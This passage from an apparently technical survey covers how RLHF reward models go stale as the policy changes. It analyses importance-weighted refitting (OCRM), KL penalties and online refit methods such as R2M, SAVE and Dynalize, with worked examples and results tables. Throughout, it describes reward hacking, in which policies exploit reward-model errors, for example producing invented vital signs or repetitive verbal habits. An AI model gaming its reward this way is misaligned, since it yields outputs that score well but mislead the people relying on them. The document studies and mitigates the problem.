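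At the later policy, the same reward model has a cosine of −0.68, because it rewards D for being longest. Refitting it to the later policy's responses gives a slope of −0.19 and a cosine of +0.68. Fitting to Bradley–Terry comparisons instead gives slopes with the same signs. The refit is the best this reward model can achieve on the later responses, but its gradient is still well short of exact.

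### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons, which costs time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones with importance weights, in a method called off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). If $\pi_1$ is the first policy and $\pi$ the current one, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_\pi=\mathbb E_{\pi_1}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)}\,\big(-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big)\right].$$

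This equals the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over pairs from the current policy. The probabilities of the prompt and of the annotator's choice are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The formula requires $\pi_1$ to give every response nonzero probability, which a language model's output layer ensures. In the example, the loss weights each comparison of B with D by 47 and each comparison of A with B by 0.44.

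An earlier method, weighted preference optimisation (WPO), multiplies the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities without dividing by the first policy's. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if the first policy was uniform over all responses.

They also prove an error bound for the weighted fit. With $n$ comparisons and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, its loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

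$$4W\,\mathfrak R_n+W\,C_\ell\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac2\delta}.$$

Here $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C_\ell$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model could fit $n$ random labels. Both terms shrink to zero as $n$ grows, so the weighted fit is consistent. An ordinary fit, judged on the distribution it was trained on, has the same bound with $W=1$. Since $\mathfrak R_n$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the weighted fit needs about $W^2$ times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, or about 2,200 times as many when $W=47$.

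The bound applies to the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that the policy converges to the best one.

### What an old comparison is worth

The bound depends on the largest weight, so it describes the worst case. The *effective sample size* better describes the typical case. It is roughly the number of new samples that would give an equally precise estimate. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, showing that $n$ old samples are equivalent to about $n/(1+\chi^2)$ new ones.

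For single responses in the example, the divisor is 12.88. A comparison needs two independently drawn responses, so its weight is the product of the two responses' weights, and the divisor is $12.88^2\approx165.8$. After reweighting, 1,000 old comparisons are only as informative as about 6 new ones, because only about 20 of the old comparisons include D, while about 580 of 1,000 new ones would.

This figure depends heavily on pairs in which both responses are D. Such pairs can be informative if D stands for a type of response, but they provide no information if D is a single fixed text. If pairs of identical responses are excluded, the old data are worth about 29 comparisons, and 1,000 new comparisons would include about 675 pairs of different responses.

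Long responses make reweighting much less efficient. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes in those probabilities multiply, and the tokens' KL divergences add. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that accurate estimation needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples in a fairly general setting. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives the related inequality $e^{\mathrm{KL}}\le1+\chi^2$. The effective share of the old comparisons is therefore at most $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence for one response.

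Suppose the divergence is 0.05 per token. For responses of 100 tokens, it adds up to 5, and 100,000 old comparisons are worth at most 4.5 new ones. For responses of 200 tokens, it adds up to 10, and the same 100,000 comparisons are worth at most 0.0002 of a new one. One policy that Feng and colleagues trained with PILAF reached a divergence of 25 from its starting point. By this formula, it would take at least $5\times10^{21}$ old comparisons to match a new one.

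*Flattening* makes the method usable by raising each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the ordinary fit, and $\eta=1$ gives the full correction. The table shows the effect of flattening on the example, including the slope of the length-based reward model.

| $\eta$ | Worth of 1,000 old comparisons | D's share of responses in the weighted fit | Slope for length |
|---|---|---|---|
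| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | +0.19 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 7% | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 68 | 17% | −0.07 |
| 1 | 6 | 35% | −0.19 |

Flattening reduces variance because a few comparisons no longer dominate the loss. It also adds bias, which even unlimited data would not remove, because the reward model is now fitted for a policy between the old one and the current one. At $\eta=0.5$, flattening recovers a little under half of the lost effective sample size, but the reward model still favours longer responses and so still pushes the policy towards D.

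Importance weights can also lose their effect in large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the weights influence a network early in training, but that this influence fades over repeated passes through the data if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Developers commonly train reward models for a single pass, which should reduce the problem.

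### Off-policy correction in practice

An exact correction would require a new reward model after every policy update. OCRM instead refits the reward model after every $k$ updates. In the main experiments, it does this after every 100,000 samples of policy training. At each refit, OCRM also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate for that policy. It also resets the network that predicts rewards for PPO and the optimiser's stored averages.

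Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on summarising Reddit posts and on a chatbot dataset limited to short responses. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs from the starting policy and to measure how often the trained policy's response beat the dataset's reference response. The table gives these win rates in per cent. RLP-SPG, one of the alternatives, refits the reward model on new responses with synthetic labels.

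| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| WPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
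| RLP-SPG | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| OCRM, one refit | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, two refits | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

With two refits, OCRM beat the best alternative by 8 to 11 points on summaries. On chat, it led by only 0.9 points with Pythia and 1.9 with Qwen. The first column averages three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points for OCRM with two refits and 2.7 for PPO. Every other result comes from a single run, so the chat differences may be noise. When a small commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with two refits. OCRM took modestly more computation than PPO, running for 653 minutes on eight graphics processors compared with 549.

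These gains are weak evidence for importance weighting, because the weights were nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues used $\eta=0.001$ and replaced the first policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture that included 10% of the current policy's. The mixture limits the raw weight to 10, and flattening then limits it to $10^{0.001}$, about 1.002. A pair that had become $e^{50}$ times less likely would still have a weight of 0.95. They liken $\eta=0.001$ to averaging the log-ratio over a response's tokens, but averaging over even their longest chat responses, 106 tokens, would correspond to $\eta\approx0.009$.

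Single runs with larger values of $\eta$, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The win rate showed no clear trend as $\eta$ increased. The published settings don't include $\eta=0$, which would be an ordinary refit on the same comparisons, so it is unclear whether the weights contributed to the improvement.

An ablation suggests that moving the KL reference, without changing the reward model, accounts for about 8 points of the full method's 12-point gain over PPO. In a single run per method, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting only the reward-predicting network and the optimiser gave 60.0%, moving only the reference gave 67.5%, and the full method with two refits reached 71.7%.

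Refitting the reward model more often made the results worse, although the theory favours refitting after every update. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the reset is responsible, because PPO estimates advantages poorly until the new value network has trained for a while.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

If a reward model is accurate only near the policy that generated its training responses, the developer can keep the new policy close to that one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the main purpose of the KL penalty. But the penalty also limits improvements that the reward model scores correctly. The table shows the exact optimum in the four-response example, where the average true reward starts at 0.53.

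| Penalty $\tau$ | D's probability with model 1 | True reward with model 1 | True reward with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Model 1 yields no more than about 0.565 under any penalty. A strong penalty avoids the damage mostly by keeping the policy from changing, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty acted like early stopping.

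The penalty's effectiveness also depends on how large the rare errors are. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed (extreme values are very unlikely) and independent of the true reward, then weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward, provided the true reward has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score while staying very close to the reference and doing no better than it on the true reward. For instance, if a worthless response has a probability of one in a million and a score of 1,000, raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08.

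Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed. But they caution that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

The chi-squared divergence penalises such rare, large increases much more heavily, and would be about 100 in the same example. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses it to train a policy directly on stored comparisons and proves that the method is robust to overoptimisation. Developers sometimes weaken the penalty on large increases instead, by clipping extreme values of the sampled log-ratios they use to estimate the KL divergence. They do this to reduce noise, but Tang and colleagues show that it adds an error that more samples don't remove. If the limit on the log-ratio were 2, the penalty per sample of D would stop growing once D's probability passed 7.4%.

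Small steps slow the policy's movement but don't limit the total distance. At a KL divergence of 0.1 from the policy that generated the compared responses, the old pairs could be worth up to 82% as many new pairs. The limit falls to 14% at a divergence of 1 and 0.25% at 3. The policies in Feng and colleagues' experiments ended at divergences between 12 and 35, so keeping a policy within a divergence of 1 would mean giving up most of the change that such training produces.

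Moving the reference, as OCRM does, lets training continue because the penalty then limits only how far the policy has moved since the last refit. But the comparisons still come from the first policy, so the policy may move further while the reward model is no more accurate.

Two findings may explain why moving the reference helped anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that moving the reference leads training to flatter regions of the objective, where the reward model is more accurate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that it can help even when the reward is exact. They construct a task in which the starting policy gives the best response at least one-sixth of the time, but following the exact policy gradient makes that response exponentially rare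 before it recovers. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because any penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is too weak to stop the decline. Moving the reference repeatedly allows a strong penalty at each stage while still letting the final policy end up far from the starting one. Some of OCRM's gain may therefore be unrelated to reward errors.

A developer can also collect labels in advance for responses that the policy might later write. Dandapanthula and colleagues call their version *envelope sampling*. It starts from the policy that optimising against the uncorrected judge would produce, and samples that policy's rarer responses more often. Their derivation assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge are both close to the current judge, which a developer usually can't verify.

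In the trivia task, correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting policy's answers left the optimised policy wrong more than 33% of the time. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, it was wrong 2.1% of the time. In another task, eight labelled notes were used to revise the judge's instructions before a model with 4 billion parameters was trained to write clinical notes. When the eight notes came from the starting policy, the share of the model's notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, it fell to 1.0%. Another language model rated the notes instead of physicians, so its errors could affect both the labels and the final comparison.

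## Refitting the reward model while the policy trains

The oldest remedy for an out-of-date reward model is to collect new human judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, includes an online version of its method that collects them throughout training and periodically retrains the reward model on them. Asghari and colleagues later shortened the interval between refits to 64 labels.

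Other methods refit the reward model on the policy's new responses without asking people to judge them. Training already produces these responses, but a refit also needs some signal that a score is wrong. The methods differ most in where they get that signal.

### Agreement between responses, and old labels

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) refits the reward model once, after a full run of RLHF. The better of its two versions, RLP-SPG, samples ten responses to each prompt from the trained policy and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group holds a big enough share of the ten, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. The reward model trains on these synthetic pairs together with the human comparisons, and policy training then starts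 over against the refitted reward model.

With a language model as judge, RLP-SPG had a 50.2% win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions, compared with 46.8% for PPO. With human judges, the win rates were 57.4% for RLP-SPG and 55.1% for PPO. Each rate has a sampling error of about 1.8 points, so the gains are modest. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, RLP-SPG mostly did worse than plain PPO.

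RLP-SPG assumes that the policy's most common answer is the best one. That is reasonable for a question with one correct answer, but less so for open-ended writing. In the four-response example, the policy gives A 60% of the time although B is better, so RLP-SPG would often train the reward model to score A above B.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, keep the old human labels and change how the reward model represents responses. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output called the critic, which learns to tell the labelled responses from the current policy's. The language model inside the reward model learns to make the two sets indistinguishable, while the scoring head keeps fitting the old comparisons. DIAL repeats this after every pass of PPO training. Wu and Choudhury tested it on prompts that sound harmful, where the policy had to either comply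 or refuse. Policies trained with DIAL improved faster than those trained against a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

They warn that the reward model can learn to make the two sets look alike without matching good responses to good ones. A changing policy makes this more likely. Suppose D made up 1% of the labelled responses and makes up 35% of the current ones. The two sets can then match only if nearly all the new D responses get representations that used to belong to A, B or C. The reward model would then score most of them as if they were better responses.

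### R2M

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) refit part of the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, also gives the reward model a second input, the policy's *hidden states*, the vectors that the policy's last layer computes for each token. They found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than those with different labels, especially in the deeper layers.

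Each step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and R2M stores the hidden states.
2. The reward model condenses each response into one vector. An attention layer uses that vector to extract information from the hidden states, and the scoring head turns a mixture of the original vector and the extracted information into a score.
3. RLOO or GRPO updates the policy, and R2M replaces the stored hidden states with newer ones.
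4. R2M treats the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It updates the attention layer and the scoring head on this pair, and leaves the rest of the reward model alone.

The original vector starts with all the weight in the mixture and gradually loses it, so the hidden states count for more as training goes on.

The loss is 0.7 times the Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.3 times a *group reward entropy*,

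$$-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat r-\mathrm{mean}(\hat r)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat r)}\right),$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Late in training, the responses in a group become alike and get nearly the same score. Huang and colleagues add the entropy term to enlarge the gaps.

The formula as written differs slightly because it divides by the standard deviation, so making every gap ten times larger leaves the entropy unchanged. The entropy is lowest when one response stands out above the rest. For four responses, it is 0.79 if one scores above three equals, 1.06 if they split two and two, and 1.21 if one scores below three equals. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 have the same entropy as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so small gaps caused by noise can count as much as large, real ones. Huang and colleagues argue that noise averages out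 because it favours each of two equally good responses equally often. A consistent error, such as a bias towards long responses, doesn't average out because it always favours the same one.

The table gives their results with GRPO. The first two columns are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the third is the win rate for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Reward model | Chat, Qwen2.5-3B | Chat, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
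|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Trained further on labelled pairs, then frozen | 22.9% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Scoring head refitted on its own labels | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M without refitting | 17.4% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

R2M was best in every column. Much of the benefit seems to come from the hidden states, because replacing them with random noise in the Llama experiment with RLOO cut the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% with a frozen reward model. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The reward model's own ranking can't be the only source of that improvement, and the policy's hidden states contain knowledge from the policy's training that the reward model may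 lack. It is harder to explain why the win rate was still 31.5% with the entropy term alone, which uses no preferred or rejected responses.

The theorem about R2M supports the method less than the experiments do. It bounds the reward model's misalignment by a constant plus a term that grows with distribution shift. R2M shrinks the constant, but the shift term is the same as for a frozen reward model, so the theorem doesn't show that R2M handles a changing policy better.

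### SAVE

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, also let the reward model label the policy's responses, but they compare each response with an expected score instead of the worst response in its group. Their method, SAVE, adds a *value head* to the reward model. The value head uses only the prompt to predict the average score $V$ of the current policy's responses. The difference $a=\hat r(y)-V$ serves as a label.

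1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. SAVE keeps a response only if $\sigma(|a|)$ reaches a cut-off, which removes responses close to the expected score. The cut-off falls during training until it reaches 0.5, where every response passes.
2. SAVE splits the remaining responses into a positive set $Y^+$ and a negative set $Y^-$ by the sign of $a$, and skips the prompt if either set is empty.
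3. It updates the whole reward model on the loss below, and then refits the value head to the average score of each group.
4. It scores and filters the same responses again with the updated reward model, and updates the policy on them.

The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y\in Y^+}\log\frac{e^{\hat r(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y'\in Y^+}e^{\hat r(y')}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{V}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y\in Y^-}e^{\hat r(y)}}.$$

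The first term pushes the positive responses above the expected score and towards one another. The second pushes the negative responses below it.

Wang and colleagues started from a public reward model with 3 billion parameters and trained it alongside each of two policies. They then measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Refit | With Qwen2.5-3B | With Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
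| More training on stored comparisons | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest score against lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group average in place of the value head | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

SAVE beat further training on stored comparisons by only 0.3 and 0.9 points. The method in the third row is close to R2M's labelling rule without the hidden states, and it gained almost nothing. Wang and colleagues explain that this rule separates the top and bottom responses even when they are equally good, so the reward model learns superficial differences.

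The drop of about seven points in the fourth row is surprising, since the value head learns to predict the group average. One possible reason is that a group's responses can all score on the same side of a learned prediction, and SAVE then skips the prompt. The actual average always has responses on both sides, unless all the scores are tied.

They also measured the policies, again with GRPO. The opponent on AlpacaEval 2 was GPT-5.2.

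| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B, length-controlled | Qwen2.5-3B, raw | Qwen3-4B, length-controlled | Qwen3-4B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 16.31% | 24.41% | 51.68% | 59.81% |
| R2M | 17.45% | 21.05% | 52.00% | 62.26% |
| SAVE | 17.85% | 21.59% | 53.28% | 62.69% |
| Refitted by SAVE, then frozen for a new policy | 20.20% | 27.72% | 54.24% | 62.40% |

The paper describes the gains over plain GRPO as consistent, but the smaller policy's raw win rate fell by almost three points when SAVE refitted the reward model during training. As the last row shows, freezing the refitted reward model and starting again with a new policy gave the best result in three of the four columns. The benefit seems to come mostly from having a better reward model, rather than from updating it as the policy changes.

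R2M's advantage over GRPO on the length-controlled measure was 1.1 and 0.3 points in this test, compared with 3.1 and 6.1 in its developers' own test. The two papers used different reward models, and one of the two policies differed, so this is only a partial replication.

### Real examples as an anchor

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) refits a video generator's reward model while the generator trains. The reward model scores the generator's noisy internal representation of a video without decoding it into images. With a frozen reward model, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28.

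CoRe refits the scoring layers ten times for every update of the generator. The outside information comes from labelled real videos. The loss trains the layers to score a good real video above both the generator's current output and a poor real video. The comparison between good and poor real videos matters because a model trained only to separate real from generated videos would learn to recognise the generator's artefacts and might learn little about quality.

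Refitting alone did not prevent collapse. When the generator was trained toward a fixed high score, the motion measure climbed to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20 as the videos became almost static. CoRe also changes the generator's objective. Once a generated video scores as high as a real one for the same prompt, raising the score further no longer improves the objective, and an additional term keeps the features of the two videos close. With these changes, the motion measure was 87 at step 600, although an appendix table lists it as between 82 and 85. The overall benchmark score rose from 83.96 to 84.92.

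The comparison doesn't show how long CoRe stays stable, because the last reported CoRe result is from before step 750. The run without these changes at the lower learning rate was still doing well at step 400 but had collapsed by step 750.

### Changing what the reward contains

A developer can also change how the reward is calculated without updating the reward model's parameters. For example, the reward can come from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a language-model judge checks for each response. If all the policy's responses to a prompt meet a criterion, or all fail it, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the advantage. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore shift weight during training towards the criteria that currently separate the policy's responses, but keep the human weights for evaluation.

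Tyagi and colleagues report that their method, POW3R, beat GRPO with ordinary rubric rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a much smaller difference in a separate comparison, where the average score across datasets rose from 70.0 before training to 73.8 with ordinary GRPO and 74.7 with POW3R. The new weights are risky because the policy no longer follows the gradient of the human-weighted score, so a minor criterion on which responses vary a lot can outweigh an important one on which they rarely differ. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses GRPO to train the model that writes the rubrics as well as the policy.

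Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, subtract penalties from a frozen reward model's score. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

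$$r_t(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda=0.5$. The method, Dynalize, drops a penalty when no sampled response triggers it any longer.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The table gives scores on independent benchmarks.

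| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". Either habit is harmless in a single response, so a reward model that scores responses one at a time can't easily detect it. Dynalize can find a habit only after it has appeared in several responses.

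The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What changes | How often | Where the new supervision comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP-SPG | The whole reward model | Once, after a full run | Agreement among the policy's responses |
| DIAL | The whole reward model | After every PPO pass | Old human labels, matched to new responses |
| R2M | Attention layer and scoring head | Every step | The reward model's own ranking and the policy's hidden states |
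| SAVE | The whole reward model | Every step | The reward model's own scores |
| CoRe | Scoring layers | Ten times per generator update | Labelled real videos |
| POW3R | Weights of the criteria | During training | Judge's verdicts on current responses |
| Dynalize | List of penalties | Every five steps | Two other language models |

### When repeated refitting settles

Refitting creates a loop. The reward model shapes the policy, and the policy writes the responses on which the reward model is next fitted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study such loops in *Performative Prediction*, which concerns predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. Let $\mathcal D(\phi)$ be the distribution of labelled responses after a policy has trained against a reward model with parameters $\phi$. Repeated refitting then follows

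$$\phi_{t+1}=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one labelled example $z$. A *stable point* is a reward model that this refit returns unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it causes.

Whether the loop reaches a stable point depends on three constants. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data move per unit change in $\phi$, the smoothness $\beta$ bounds how much the loss gradient changes per unit change in the data, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss in $\phi$. If two reward models are a distance $d$ apart, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$ and their loss gradients by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, the two refitted models are at most $(\beta\varepsilon/\gamma)\,d$ apart. If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, every refit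 shrinks the distance, and the loop converges to a single stable point.

With the reward model that scores responses only by length, repeated refitting can either settle or oscillate, depending on the KL penalty $\tau$. Suppose that after each refit the policy moves to its KL-regularised optimum, with the first policy as the reference, and that people then give exact ratings to unlimited responses from the new policy. With $\tau=0.2$, the fitted slopes are 0.19, 0.06, 0.16 and 0.09, and they settle at 0.12. With $\tau=0.1$, the same slope changes the policy more, and the fitted slopes are 0.19, −0.18, 0.28 and −0.45, eventually alternating between about 0.30 and −0.50. The policy's true reward then alternates between 0.42 and 0.21, both below its initial 0.53, even though every label is correct. At this penalty, moving the slope only halfway to each new fit makes it settle at 0.08. Small,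 frequent updates can therefore be safer than complete refits.

A neural reward model has no guaranteed minimum curvature, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the theorem does indicate that it helps if the policy reacts less to each change in the scores.

Reaching a stable point doesn't guarantee a good policy. If the ratings are exact, the reward model is fitted by least squares and the policy is at its KL-regularised optimum, the formula for the two-level problem implies that small changes to the reward model can't improve the true objective at a stable point. In the example with $\tau=0.2$, the stable slope is the best this reward model can achieve, but it gives a true reward of 0.56, compared with 0.61 for an accurate model. Other problems may have several stable points, some much worse than others.

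Limited labels make bad stable points more likely, because refitting corrects overrated responses much more reliably than underrated ones. People soon label overrated responses because the policy writes them often, but they rarely see underrated ones. Suppose the reward model scores B, the best response, at −1 and scores the others correctly. With $\tau=0.1$, the policy then writes B about once in seven million responses, so we can't realistically collect enough new labels to find the error. The policy's true reward stays at 0.50, whereas it would be 0.66 with an accurate reward model. Deliberate exploration when choosing pairs for people to label can bring such responses back.

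Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable point from the reward model with the lowest loss after the data have responded to it. They prove that the two are close when the sensitivity is low. But both are defined by prediction error, which, as in the two-level problem, doesn't measure how good the policy is.

### Refits that confirm their own mistakes

All these calculations assume that labels come from outside the training loop. R2M and SAVE take their labels from the reward model, so they face the main objection to refitting without new judgements, which is that it may only strengthen the reward model's existing errors.

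If the labels on new pairs follow the reward model's own predicted preference probabilities, the Bradley–Terry gradient is zero on average because the predictions already match the label probabilities. Every reward model is then a stable point, including model 1, which gives the worst response the highest score.

Treating the higher-scoring response as the certain winner makes this worse. In a group of A, A, B and D, model 1 ranks D first and A last, so a Bradley–Terry step on that pair raises D's score and lowers A's. SAVE's filter doesn't prevent this, because it removes responses scored close to the value head's prediction and keeps those scored far from it, even when the scores are wrong. If the value head predicts model 1's average score for this group, 0.675, and the cut-off is 0.54, SAVE discards B for being too close to the average and keeps D as the only positive response.

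Self-labelling can still help when most labels are right and the errors are scattered, because a pattern learned from the correct labels can override isolated mistakes. It can't correct errors that the reward model makes consistently, and those are the errors a policy learns to exploit. SAVE's theoretical argument doesn't remove this difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe training as a contest in which the policy finds responses that raise the reward model's loss and the reward model learns to reduce it. But this loss is computed from the reward model's own labels, so a low value shows that the model's predictions match those labels, whether or not the labels are correct.

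The experiments support the objection for simple self-labelling. Of the two simpler self-labelling methods compared with SAVE, one gained almost nothing and the other lost accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation test, refitting the scoring head on its own labels lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 67.0%. Further training on labelled pairs lowered it about as much, so self-labelling may not be the whole cause. Self-labelling isn't always harmful, since the complete versions of R2M and SAVE improved on a frozen reward model in most tests. However, R2M also uses information from the policy, and SAVE's gains in accuracy are small.

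In DIAL's experiments on fixed datasets, fresh labels helped much more under some shifts than others. When the shift was from English to Korean, Thai or Chinese, adapting to unlabelled responses usually came within a few points of the accuracy that labels in the new language gave. When the shift was from short fragments of arguments to whole student essays, adapting raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.52 to 0.58, whereas training on labelled essays gave 0.86. Wu and Choudhury attribute the larger gap to how much the essay task differs from the fragment task. A policy that has only changed its style may resemble the language shift, but one that has found a new way to exploit the reward model probably resembles the shift to essays.

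Adding outside information to the reward model only once doesn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues used the habits that Dynalize had found to build about 15,000 new training pairs. In each pair, the preferred response had a high score and triggered no penalty, while the rejected one triggered at least one. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and about 30,000 original examples, but its test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained against the retrained model still improved on the counselling benchmark at first, then got worse while its reward score kept rising. Most of the habits that Dynalize found in this run were new. Adding penalties during training again gave better results than using the retrained reward model alone.
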